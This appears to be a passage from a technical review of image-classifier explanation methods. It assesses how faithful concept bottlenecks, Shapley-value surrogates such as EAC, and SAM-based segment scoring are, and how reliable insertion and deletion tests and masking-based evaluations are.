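The drop in average accuracy is much larger on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. SEG-MIL-CBM averages 85.7%, compared with 97.3% for an ordinarily trained network, but it raises accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.0% to 72.0%. Methods designed only for robustness do better on both measures, with up to 92.9% on the worst combination.

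Eisenberg and colleagues also gave the Waterbirds model only the parts of 1,000 images outside its masks. Its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 61.3%. It was still right for 91% and 97% of images in two of the four groups, but for only 30% and 35% in the other two. We would expect this pattern from a model that predicts the bird from the background, so the model has probably learned that shortcut and uses it when the bird is missing.

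The test of the segment scores used 3,000 photographs from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. It set the features of chosen segments to zero, recalculated everything else and checked whether the prediction changed.

| How they ranked the segments | Prediction kept with only the top segment | Prediction changed without the top five |
|---|---|---|
| SEG-MIL-CBM's contributions | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Attention weights only | 90.5% | 22.2% |
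| CLIP's score for the segment | 84.9% | 17.6% |
| Segment size | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| Random segments of the same size | 83.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 68.2% | 6.9% |

The contributions rank segments better than any of the simple alternatives, but most of the improvement over random choice comes from segment size. Random segments of the same size keep the prediction in 83.3% of cases. The attention weights do just as well without the concept scores, so this test provides no evidence for the concept names attached to the segments. Removing the top five segments leaves 78% of predictions unchanged, possibly because the masks overlap and a bird's head removed with one mask can remain visible in another.

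The researchers tested the names separately by comparing them with human-labelled attributes, such as the colour of a bird's belly. On a measure of ranking quality, the concept contributions scored 18.4%, names attached by attention alone scored 17.1%, and random attributes scored 11.2%. Among the top five attributes, the names attached by attention were correct more often than those from the concept contributions, at 29.9% against 26.3%. The evidence that SEG-MIL-CBM attaches the right concepts to its segments is therefore weak.

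ProtoMask also processes segments separately, but it compares them with examples instead of words. It crops the photograph to the box around each mask and computes a feature vector for each crop. Each of its prototypes is the feature vector of a crop from a training image. For each prototype, the model keeps only the similarity to the closest crop in the new photograph, and a linear layer turns these similarities into class scores. A user can therefore trace each contribution to one crop of the photograph and one training example. Meinert and colleagues report 73.0% accuracy on CUB with masks from SAM 2, but 60.1% with masks from another segmentation method, SLIT. In such a model, a poor choice of segmentation method harms the predictions as well as the explanations.

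### When another model supplies the concept labels

SEG-MIL-CBM gets its concept scores from CLIP, which can make mistakes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a simpler kind of model. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained network's feature layers frozen. It adds a layer that converts the features into scores for concepts such as "red" or "striped", followed by a new classifier that uses only those scores. Training images rarely come with concept labels, so an outside model often supplies them.

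Label errors don't always matter. Let δ be the outside model's label minus the true label, and let hⱼ be feature j. The concept layer trained on the outside labels is also the best one for the true labels if

average of δ · hⱼ = 0 for every feature j

Errors unrelated to the features push the training in different directions and cancel out, but systematic errors don't. If the outside model detects a boat wherever there is water, its errors correlate with the water features, and the layer learns to give those features a high score for "boat".

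Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on synthetic pictures of objects with known shapes, colours and textures, divided into 36 classes. They measured how often the concept scores were right and how well the new classifier did. They also replaced that classifier with the true rule for deriving the class from the concepts, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with true rule |
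|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The random errors did almost no harm. If they were random flips of yes-or-no labels, they don't strictly meet the condition above, because a true "yes" can only be wrong in one direction. But they only move the average labels for "yes" and "no" to 0.75 and 0.25, so a cut-off at ½ still separates the two. The outside models made systematic errors, which the trained classifier hid by learning to use the faulty scores. Grounding DINO's labels gave almost useless scores despite 85% correct concepts, presumably because most concepts are absent from most pictures, so "absent" is usually right. The researchers attribute its failure to the unfamiliar images, which show geometric shapes on a white background, so it may do much better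 on photographs.

Concepts learned from another set of images can fail in the same way, even with correct labels. A concept layer trained on pictures in a very different style got 77% of concepts right on the real task. The trained classifier still reached 100% accuracy, but the true rule reached only 21%.

High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, since random concepts can achieve it too. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts with random mixtures of features and got nearly the same accuracy as with a similar number of real concepts. Enough random mixtures preserve the information in the feature vector, and the new classifier can recover it. Similarly, removing the training term that ties SEG-MIL-CBM's scores to CLIP's changed its accuracy on Waterbirds by no more than the normal variation between runs.

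Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept score "faithful" when it matches the real presence of the concept, rather than when the network uses it. In these models, the classifier uses every score, and the scores' contributions sum exactly to its output. The explanation fails when a label doesn't match what its score responds to. For example, "Boat: +3" may be correct arithmetic, but if the score responds to water, the user draws the wrong conclusion.

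### Which classifier does the explanation describe?

One objection to FaCT, SEG-MIL-CBM and post-hoc bottleneck models is that each is a new classifier. Their explanations are exact for their own predictions, but the user may want to understand a classifier that is already in use. For that purpose, the new model is a surrogate. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the two models make the same predictions, because two classifiers that are both 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of images.

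Keeping the original feature layers does not guarantee that a post-hoc bottleneck model's concepts are meaningful. Under simplifying assumptions, Schmalwasser and colleagues construct a classifier that recovers the original features from random, meaningless concepts and then applies the original final layer. Its outputs match the original network's exactly, so it would have perfect surrogate fidelity and its concept contributions would sum exactly to the network's output.

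The best reply is to stop using the old classifier. If a hospital replaces its network with FaCT, the explanations describe the model that makes the decisions, not an imitation of it. For this reason, Rudin recommends interpretable models over explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions. However, FaCT was less accurate, by a few points on most of the datasets above and by almost 12 points on average for Waterbirds.

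This reply doesn't help someone who can't replace the classifier, such as an auditor investigating a decision a company's system made last year. The auditor can still use MCD and HU-MCD, which leave the network unchanged, but only with access to its features and weights. An auditor who can only submit images has to hide parts of them and record how the output changes.

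## Insertion and deletion experiments

Hiding parts of an image and recording the output is also the usual way to check an explanation. If the top-ranked regions matter to the network, revealing them should quickly raise the class probability, and hiding them should quickly lower it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko turned this idea into the insertion and deletion tests in 2018. Most of the evidence that concept-mask explanations are faithful comes from these tests.

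### The area under the curve

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and reveals regions in the order of importance given by the explanation. The deletion test starts from the full photograph and hides regions in the same order. After each step, the target network computes a new probability for the class it originally predicted. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of these probabilities, which papers often multiply by 100. A faithful ranking should score high on insertion and low on deletion.

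With Sₖ for the k top-ranked regions and u(S) for the network's output when only S is visible, the insertion score for n regions is

AUC = (1/n) Σₖ [u(Sₖ₋₁) + u(Sₖ)] / 2, for k from 1 to n

Suppose a photograph has four masks: a dog's head, its body, a sofa and a wall. As in the earlier example, the probability of "dog" is 0 with neither part of the dog visible, 0.90 with one part and 0.95 with both. The sofa and the wall make no difference. For the ranking head, body, sofa, wall, the curves are:

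| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Deletion | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The areas are 0.82 for insertion and 0.34 for deletion. A ranking that put the sofa and the wall first would score 0.34 for insertion and 0.82 for deletion. The scores swap because, when both tests use the same baseline fill, hiding regions from the top of a ranking produces the same images as revealing them from the bottom. A ranking's deletion score is therefore the insertion score of the reversed ranking.

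Random rankings therefore get the same average score on both tests. In this example that average is 0.65, so an insertion score of 0.65 can be no better than chance. The insertion score minus the deletion score is easier to interpret, since it averages zero for random rankings.

### A test of order

The main strength of these tests is that they check a surrogate's ranking against the target network, which produces the curve. But they use only the order of the scores, so an explanation that gives the dog's head 0.50 and its body 0.45 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.94 and 0.01. A surrogate could therefore be wrong about the size of every effect and still get a perfect result.

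Correct Shapley values don't guarantee the best score either. Suppose the first wheel added to an image of a bicycle raises the class probability by 0.60, the second wheel adds nothing, and the frame always adds 0.35. The Shapley values are 0.30 for each wheel and 0.35 for the frame, so the frame ranks first. This ranking scores 0.59 on insertion, while the order wheel, frame, wheel scores 0.68, even though it puts two equally important wheels at opposite ends. The Shapley ranking does better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.56 against 0.68. A surrogate error that moved one wheel to the top would therefore improve the insertion score and worsen the deletion score.

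### EAC against its rivals

Sun and colleagues tested EAC on ResNet-50 with photographs from ImageNet and from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They compared it with methods including LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network's layers, and CRAFT, which extracts concepts from the network's features. The variant marked with an asterisk joins DeepLIFT's pixels into regions by simple image processing.

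| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.4 | 23.8 | 83.4 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 25.3 | 79.0 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 25.3 | 78.2 | 17.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 64.5 | 26.6 | 54.6 | 20.1 |
| CRAFT | 60.4 | 54.7 | 51.5 | 44.9 |
| DeepLIFT* | 14.7 | 40.6 | 8.6 | 49.7 |

EAC did best in all four columns, but by much more on insertion than on deletion. On ImageNet insertion, LIME came second, 6.8 points behind EAC, although Sun and colleagues call DeepLIFT the second-best method and put EAC's lead at 8.2 points. On deletion, EAC led both methods by only 1.5 points on ImageNet and by less than one point on COCO. Random sampling probably doesn't explain these small leads, since EAC's scores varied by less than 0.05 points over three runs. That figure doesn't measure how much the results would vary with different photographs.

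Comparisons with the weakest rivals are not informative. CRAFT's insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet are only 5.7 points apart, so its ranking was hardly better than chance. DeepLIFT* did worse than chance, and reversing its ranking would have given 40.6 for insertion and 14.7 for deletion. Sun and colleagues take these results as a sign that simple image processing groups pixels badly and that SAM does it better. But poor grouping should push a ranking towards chance, not below it. More likely, the comparison was faulty or the tests never revealed the whole image for these variants.

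### Regions and scoring changed together

EAC used SAM masks, whereas the main methods it was compared with used superpixels. EAC also scored its regions differently, so the comparison can't show whether its better results came from the masks or the scoring.

The choice of regions can affect the insertion score even if every method ranks its regions perfectly. Suppose a dog fills 30% of a photograph and the network's output equals the visible share of the dog. SAM returns 20 masks, one of which is the dog, while a superpixel algorithm returns 50 equal patches, 15 of them on the dog. Both rankings put the dog first. If each region counts as one step, SAM's insertion curve reaches its maximum after 1 of 20 steps and scores 97.5, while the superpixel curve takes 15 of 50 steps and scores 85. If the horizontal axis counts pixels instead, both score 85.

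Petsiuk and colleagues' original version avoids this problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states the test formally and notes that the number of pixels revealed at each step doesn't depend on the explanation. Sun and colleagues describe revealing one concept after another but don't specify whether the axis counts concepts or pixels.

Insertion may favour large regions for another reason. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) studies explanations of video classifiers that mark each position as either important or unimportant. It proves that insertion rewards the larger of two faithful explanations if the extra positions also carry evidence, and that deletion does not. The proof doesn't strictly apply to EAC, which ranks all its regions, but such a bias would produce EAC's large lead on insertion and small lead on deletion. Kong and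 colleagues found a similar problem with ultrasound scans, where EAC got high insertion scores by showing nearly the whole scan.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024) measured how much each part of an explanation method matters. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, they combined different regions, ways of sampling coalitions and scoring formulas into more than 300 methods. They tested these in almost a billion runs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, including ResNet-50. They evaluated each method by the difference between an insertion-type score and a deletion-type score.

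With thousands of random coalitions, the formulas of LIME, KernelSHAP and two other methods all scored between 24.0 and 25.8. The choice of regions and smoothing the scores across their borders both had significant effects. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that their results cast doubt on studies that compare complete methods without controlling for such differences. They tested only square grids and superpixels, so their results don't show how much SAM masks help, but their criticism applies directly to EAC's main comparison.

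Scores also depended on how the coalitions were sampled. With 400 coalitions, LIME's formula scored 24.1 on random ones, while KernelSHAP's formula scored only 17.3 on coalitions from a scheme similar to KernelSHAP's default, which starts with nearly full and nearly empty images. This may help explain why KernelSHAP did so badly in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Hasić also estimated Shapley values for superpixels on ResNet-50, but by Monte Carlo sampling, and got insertion scores of 82.3 and 80.7 with two superpixel algorithms. Sun and colleagues' KernelSHAP got 64.5. The two experiments may differ in their images and fill, but a gap of at least 16 points between two estimates of the same quantity suggests that Sun and colleagues' KernelSHAP baseline was unusually weak. Hasić's better score, obtained without SAM or a surrogate, is only about one point below EAC's 83.4.

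A cleaner design keeps the scoring the same and changes only the regions. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) do this in *MorphoSHAP*, where they use KernelSHAP to score nested light and dark shapes and compare the result with KernelSHAP on about 50 superpixels per image. They argue that changing the regions changes the players in the Shapley calculation, so the explanation changes even though the formula stays the same. Across five datasets and three networks, they report strong insertion and deletion results for their shapes, which beat competing methods on several of the datasets. Comparing SAM masks with superpixels in the same way, using EAC's surrogate for both, would show what SAM contributes.

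### The missing comparison

Sun and colleagues did vary the surrogate separately. In an ablation study, which changes one component at a time, they calculated Shapley values by the same Monte Carlo method on PIE, on a linear surrogate, and on a version of PIE that learned its own final layer instead of copying the network's. The scores are averages of ten runs:

| Model used for scoring | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
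|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 81.8 | 12.5 | 87.1 | 13.7 |
| Linear surrogate | 78.1 | 14.1 | 74.9 | 14.4 |
| PIE without the shared layer | 50.4 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 38.4 |
| Original network | N/A | N/A | N/A | N/A |

PIE beats the linear surrogate in every column, by 0.7 to 12.2 points, but it is slower, taking about 245 seconds on ImageNet compared with about 35. Because both methods are surrogates, the result shows which of the two gives a better ranking, but not how much either loses compared with the network.

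The very low scores without the shared layer probably reflect a training failure, so they aren't strong evidence for copying it. A surrogate that is free to learn its final layer can learn the network's own, so it can express everything that PIE can. On COCO its insertion and deletion scores are only 4.5 points apart, so it ranked the masks little better than chance. Even a crude surrogate should do better than that after enough training, as the linear one did. The experiment suggests only that copying the layer makes training easier under these settings.

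The last row matters most for faithfulness. It would use the same masks and the same Shapley calculation, with the target network in place of the surrogate, so any difference from PIE would be the effect of the surrogate. If the target network scored 90 on ImageNet insertion, the surrogate would be reducing PIE's ranking quality by about eight points. If it scored 82, this test would detect no loss from using the surrogate.

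Sun and colleagues left the row empty because of the computing time, but they mention that the original network's AUC was much lower than the surrogates'. They don't specify whether they mean insertion or deletion. A much lower insertion AUC is hard to believe, because it would have to be well below 50.4 on ImageNet or 42.9 on COCO. Hasić's 82.3 shows that Monte Carlo Shapley values on the original ResNet-50 can give a good ranking, at least for superpixels. If they meant deletion, a much lower AUC would make the original network better than PIE.

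Running the comparison on a hundred photographs would be enough to detect a large loss. It would take about half a day, based on the earlier estimate of about seven minutes per image for 500 random orders.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) makes this comparison for a different kind of surrogate, an altered image network used to compute heatmaps from hidden layers. Averaged over several ImageNet networks and layers, the surrogate's insertion score was 2.1% higher than the original's, which is slightly better, but its deletion score was 11.8% higher, which is clearly worse. The paper suggests that the original network may rely on fewer pixels, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. A surrogate can therefore look harmless on one test and harmful on the other, though this result doesn't show what PIE loses.

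### Two deletion scores for the same method

EAC's deletion score on ImageNet is 23.8 in the main comparison and 12.5 in the ablation study, although the method and dataset are the same. The gap of 11.3 points is more than seven times EAC's lead over LIME. EAC's scores vary by only a few hundredths of a point between runs of the main comparison, so random sampling can't explain the gap. Sun and colleagues give no reason for it.

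Zaval and Ozer independently reran the original EAC on ResNet-50 with 10,000 random images each from ImageNet and COCO, and their results support the main comparison. They got 84.0 for insertion and 23.6 for deletion on ImageNet, and 83.9 and 17.3 on COCO. All four scores are within a point of Sun and colleagues' main results, so the ablation study must have used a different set-up, perhaps a small or unusual set of images or a different version of the network.

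The version of the network matters because the curves plot its probabilities. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that insertion and deletion curves from different networks aren't directly comparable unless their outputs have the same calibration, meaning that their probabilities are equally reliable estimates of being right. A less confident network would lower the deletion curve even if the ranking were no better. But it would normally lower the insertion curve too, and EAC's insertion score on ImageNet fell by only 1.6 points, so lower confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, PIE's 12.5 can't be compared with LIME's 25.3. Comparisons within the ablation study may still be valid if all its rows share the same set-up.

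### A more flexible surrogate

Zaval and Ozer's main experiment is the cleanest evidence that a surrogate's form affects the ranking. They kept SAM, the frozen final layer and the Shapley calculation, and only made the trainable part of PIE nonlinear. Each result is an average of three runs:

| Surrogate | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
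| Nonlinear, tanh | 85.6 | 22.1 | 85.2 | 16.1 |
| Nonlinear, ReLU | 85.2 | 22.6 | 84.9 | 16.4 |
| Original, linear | 84.0 | 23.6 | 83.9 | 17.3 |
| Nonlinear, sigmoid | 83.6 | 24.4 | 83.6 | 17.8 |

The tanh version improves on the original by 1.2 to 1.6 points in every column. Each average covers 10,000 images, so a gain of this size is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling of images. It suggests that the linear surrogate ranks some masks in the wrong order.

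But the sigmoid version can also represent interactions between masks, and it did worse than the linear version in every column. So nonlinearity alone is not enough, and how well each version trains under the same settings must matter too. Zaval and Ozer trained every version for 50 rounds at the same learning rate, so better settings might change the order. The higher scores also don't establish that the tanh version approximates the network more closely, because a surrogate can improve its ranking without predicting the network's outputs more accurately, as the bicycle example shows.

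### ASE, without a surrogate

ASE scores each mask on the target network itself, by showing it alone and by hiding it from the full photograph. Hasić tested it on 10,000 random ImageNet images. The table also includes Hasić's Monte Carlo Shapley values for superpixels from the Quickshift algorithm, which use the original network too. Each cell gives insertion and then deletion:

| Network | ASE | EAC | Shapley values on superpixels |
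|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.1 / 9.0 | 83.4 / 23.8 | 82.3 / 24.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 90.7 / 6.6 | 74.7 / 6.0 | 80.9 / 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.9 / 6.2 | 89.6 / 17.3 | 81.8 / 16.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.0 / 2.6 | 73.6 / 6.6 | 61.6 / 8.0 |

ASE beats EAC in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin, and takes 1.6 seconds per image instead of 60. Hasić writes that ASE outperforms the other methods on every network and both tests, but EAC's 6.0 beats ASE's 6.6 on deletion for MobileNet. That gap is small next to ASE's 16-point lead on insertion for the same network.

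The EAC figures are identical to the last digit to those Sun and colleagues published, so Hasić evidently copied them instead of running EAC again. Hasić reports drawing the images with the same random seed, which would give the same photographs but would not guarantee the same network weights, fill or way of counting steps. On MobileNet, the Shapley values score higher than EAC on insertion and much higher on deletion, as they would if Hasić used a more confident version of the network. The MobileNet comparison may therefore provide little evidence about either method.

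ASE also changes the masks and the rule for combining them into a score, so its advantage can't be credited to the absence of a surrogate. It adds masks from SAM 2, and a residual mask that ensures insertion ends with the complete photograph. EAC's masks leave gaps, and if the test never fills them, EAC's insertion curve may end below the network's original probability. Running ASE's scoring on EAC's masks, with EAC's fill, would separate these effects.

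Another objection is that ASE's score closely resembles the insertion and deletion tests. ASE ranks masks by the gain from showing a mask alone plus the loss from hiding it. The gain is exactly how far the insertion curve would rise if that mask were inserted first, and the loss is how far the deletion curve would fall if it were deleted first. A good result therefore partly follows from how the score is defined.

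The result still has some value despite the resemblance, because after the first step the curves depend on combinations of masks that ASE never tried, and its ranking still did well. The test also measures something real about the network. But a method that searched for the order with the best area would get the highest possible score by construction, and in the bicycle example it would rank one wheel first and the other last on insertion. ASE's high scores are good evidence that it finds masks with large effects at the two extremes, but weaker evidence that its scores describe how the network uses the masks together.

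These figures come from Hasić's July 2025 summary, when the full paper was still under review. Hasić and Krivic published it that September at the ICANN conference on neural networks.

### Changing the regions and keeping LIME

Knab and colleagues avoided the main fault in EAC's comparison when they tested DSEG-LIME. They kept LIME as the scoring method and changed only how they divided the image, comparing SAM with four superpixel algorithms. They also tuned the algorithms to return a similar number of regions, so that SAM would not benefit from fewer, larger regions.

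They used 100 selected ImageNet photographs and limited each explanation to at most three regions. Most of their tests are simpler than an area under a curve. One hides the whole explanation and counts how often the prediction changes. Another shows only the explanation and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The table compares SAM with SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm, using ordinary LIME:

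| Network | Changed when hidden: SAM | Changed when hidden: SLIC | Kept when shown alone: SAM | Kept when shown alone: SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 77 | 74 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 48 | 42 |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 | 37 | 27 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 46 | 43 |

SAM does better than SLIC in every row, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the network. On EfficientNetB4, hiding the explanation changes the prediction almost twice as often with SAM as with SLIC. On ConvNeXt, the gap is only three images in a hundred, which could easily be chance. SAM isn't always the best choice, since Watershed, another superpixel algorithm, kept the prediction in 79 cases on EfficientNetB4, two more than SAM.

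SAM's explanations also cover more of the image, about 17% on EfficientNetB4 compared with 15% for SLIC. Hiding more of an image makes the prediction more likely to change, but a difference of two percentage points is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 images.

The test most similar to the standard one gave opposite results with two versions of LIME. Knab and colleagues hid regions in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve until the predicted class changed. Their areas can exceed 1, so they aren't on the same scale as Sun and colleagues' scores, but lower is still better. With ordinary LIME on EfficientNetB4, SAM did worse than SLIC (1.12 versus 0.81), but with GLIME, which samples coalitions differently, it did much better (0.45 versus 0.81).

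LIME and GLIME gave nearly the same scores with every superpixel algorithm, but their scores differed with SAM. The same gap appears on the other three networks, and Knab and colleagues give no reason for it. The two variants performed almost equally well with SAM in the simpler tests, so a plausible explanation is an error in how the program produced one set of areas. The simpler tests are safer evidence until someone finds the cause.

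A supplementary experiment suggests that the benefit isn't specific to SAM. Knab and colleagues replaced it with DETR, which people would judge worse at segmentation, and tested 50 photographs. Hiding the explanation changed the prediction for 34 photographs with DETR, 34 with SAM 2 and 21 with SLIC. DETR's explanations covered about twice as much of the image as SAM 2's, which probably helped it. Still, object-sized regions may matter more than precise outlines.

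### DSEG-LIME against EAC

In an appendix, Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with EAC on a ResNet and 50 photographs. Both methods start from SAM, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the scoring:

| Test | EAC | DSEG-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction kept with only the explanation visible | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Prediction changed with the explanation hidden | 38 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
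| Prediction kept with the less relevant regions replaced | 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Area under the deletion curve | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Share of the image in the explanation | 11% | 25% |
| Seconds per image | 327 | 8 |

EAC did considerably better in the first two tests, with explanations less than half as large. Larger explanations should do better on both tests, so size can't explain EAC's advantage. But the two methods score different masks. EAC can choose among nested masks, whereas DSEG-LIME keeps only the largest ones and assigns the gaps to them, so EAC may have done better because it had smaller masks available.

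The number of samples may also help explain EAC's success. DSEG-LIME fitted its linear model to 256 coalitions. Knab and colleagues report that it improves markedly with more samples, and that its computation time then becomes comparable to EAC's. They attribute EAC's success partly to its use of the network's internal representations, but EAC copies only the final layer.

Two of EAC's results look suspicious. Its deletion area of 0.01 would mean that the prediction nearly always changed as soon as the test began, but in 12 of the 50 photographs the prediction did not change even with EAC's whole explanation hidden. EAC's area may be on a different scale from the others. EAC also scored 1 out of 50 in the third test but 35 in the first, although both tests keep the explanation and remove the rest. According to Knab and colleagues, the two tests differ mainly in what replaces the removed regions.

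Knab and colleagues also write that EAC, unlike DSEG-LIME, does not work with arbitrary models. They are right that EAC can't explain a classifier that only accepts images and returns probabilities, because PIE needs the weights of the final layer. But the results on ViT and MobileNet show that EAC isn't limited to ResNets.

### Concepts shared across images

Grobrügge and colleagues adapted the tests to compare HU-MCD with ACE and MCD. These methods group regions from many photographs into concepts, so each step reveals or hides all the regions of one concept in the image. The curve plots the share of images that the network classifies correctly against the share of pixels hidden, so a method can't gain an advantage by revealing or hiding more pixels in each step.

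Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on a ResNet-50, using 50 validation photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. HU-MCD's curves were better than those of the other two methods on both insertion and deletion. Insertion was the harder test, and ACE did hardly better than chance on it. The gap between HU-MCD and MCD was also smaller on insertion, where HU-MCD's accuracy was higher than MCD's or about the same. The paper gives the curves but not the areas under them, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

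HU-MCD and ACE differ in which regions they use, how they feed them to the network and how they score them, so the comparison varies all three at once. The scoring seriously handicaps ACE in a test on single images, because ACE ranks concepts for a whole class while HU-MCD ranks them separately for each photograph. If jerseys matter most for "basketball" in general, ACE reveals the jersey first even in a photograph where the network relied on the ball.

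MCD is a closer match because HU-MCD splits the logit the same way. HU-MCD differs mainly in that it draws its regions with SAM instead of a coarse grid and keeps hidden pixels out of the network's calculations. Either change could explain the better curves. Grobrügge and colleagues included only concepts that appear in at least 75% of the images, to obtain meaningful averages. The results therefore apply to a class's common concepts. A rare concept, such as a hand holding a frog in a few of the photographs, could have the wrong score without affecting the curves.

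## What hiding part of an image can and cannot show

Shapley values, the training data for EAC's surrogate, and insertion and deletion tests all come from running the network on photographs with regions hidden. Classifiers normally learn from complete photographs, so their training does little to determine how they respond to a photograph with a large grey hole. If the probability of "dog" falls when grey covers the dog, the cause may be the missing dog or the added grey.

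### The same error at every step

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a leash and a wall, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. The wall doesn't matter, because the probability would be the same in front of any other wall. But large grey areas disrupt this network, so covering the wall with grey lowers the probability by 0.45. Covering the leash with grey lowers it by 0.10, and this drop comes from losing the leash, not from the grey. Without the dog, the probability is always 0.

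The Shapley values are then 0.675 for the dog, 0.225 for the wall and 0.05 for the leash. The wall ranks above the leash only because the grey distorts the network's outputs. A surrogate that matched the network on every coalition would reproduce those outputs and give the same wrong scores. An insertion test with the same grey would also rely on them, and would even give the wrong ranking a better result, since revealing the wall after the dog raises the curve from 0.40 to 0.85, while revealing the leash raises it only to 0.50.

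### Crosswords and mazes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this distortion missingness bias and show how large it can be. They divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the squares. With half of each image hidden at random, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was hidden, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were hidden first.

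They then ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours. The top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random rankings would. In a deletion-type test, the ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate with its own LIME ranking, one from a second ResNet, one from a vision transformer, and a random one, so the test could not distinguish an explanation of the network from chance.

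Scattered black squares are probably a worst case, because they look like a crossword. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) greyed out regions of a ResNet-50's input in random order and found that the area under its accuracy curve was 0.24 with squares and 0.46 with superpixels. Concept masks make fewer and larger holes, so they may cause less of this confusion, but hiding ten of twenty masks can still leave a strange picture.

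The network's training matters too. Jain and colleagues trained theirs with only basic cropping and flipping. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared two ResNet-50s in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* and found that the one with more elaborate training stayed confident in the correct class even when plain colour covered much of the image. Two papers that both use "ResNet-50" can therefore get different deletion scores from identical masks.

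Missingness bias also occurs in medical classifiers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant areas, the prediction changed to "healthy" with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on complete and masked images. If p꜀ and q꜀ are the shares of complete and masked images that get class c, then

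bias = Σ꜀ q꜀ ln(q꜀ / p꜀)

A classifier that labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only a fifth of the masked ones has a bias of 0.19. The measure uses only the totals for each label, so the bias would be zero if masking made the classifier wrongly switch equal numbers of scans to and from "tumor".

### The outline of a hidden dog

A more accurate mask can reveal the shape of the object it hides. If grey covers a dog exactly, the network may recognise the dog from the outline of the hole. Suppose the photograph with the dog hidden still gives "dog" a probability of 0.30, while the dog alone and the full photograph each give 0.95. A completely grey image, which has no outline, gives 0. The Shapley values are then 0.80 for the dog and 0.15 for the background, although the background contributed only a border around the hole.

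Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the filled image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information the filled image gives about the class. On the right, the first term is the information the image gives once the mask is known, which is what a removal test should measure. The second is the information the mask's shape and position give alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the fill is a colour that occurs nowhere else in the photograph, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and all the information leaked by the mask remains.

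These quantities describe what an ideal classifier could learn from the outline, but an ordinary classifier may not use it. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 by covering the main object in photographs it had classified correctly. They then cut each mask into quarters and swapped the diagonally opposite ones, which kept the hidden area the same size but destroyed the outline. Swapping also uncovered parts of the object, so only the comparison between masking methods is informative. With the outline intact, grey and black fills gave higher accuracy than a technique that keeps hidden pixels out of the network's calculations, but with the outline broken they gave lower accuracy. This suggests that the network recognised some objects from the outline of the mask.

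For sunglasses and obelisks, covering the object in black or grey harmed the network's predictions much less than removing it from the calculations, probably partly because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Colour can also cause the opposite error, making the hidden object seem more important than it was. With a black fill, the network often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse.

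A looser mask, such as a rectangle, would hide the outline but also the surroundings. A test of whether a classifier relies on sunglasses, for example, must leave the nose and ears visible. Softer fills don't solve the problem either. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each segment with its own average colour hides less from a classifier than using one colour for all segments, especially when there are many. *IBO* (2024), which studies fills for tissue images, points out that blurring also leaves information behind.

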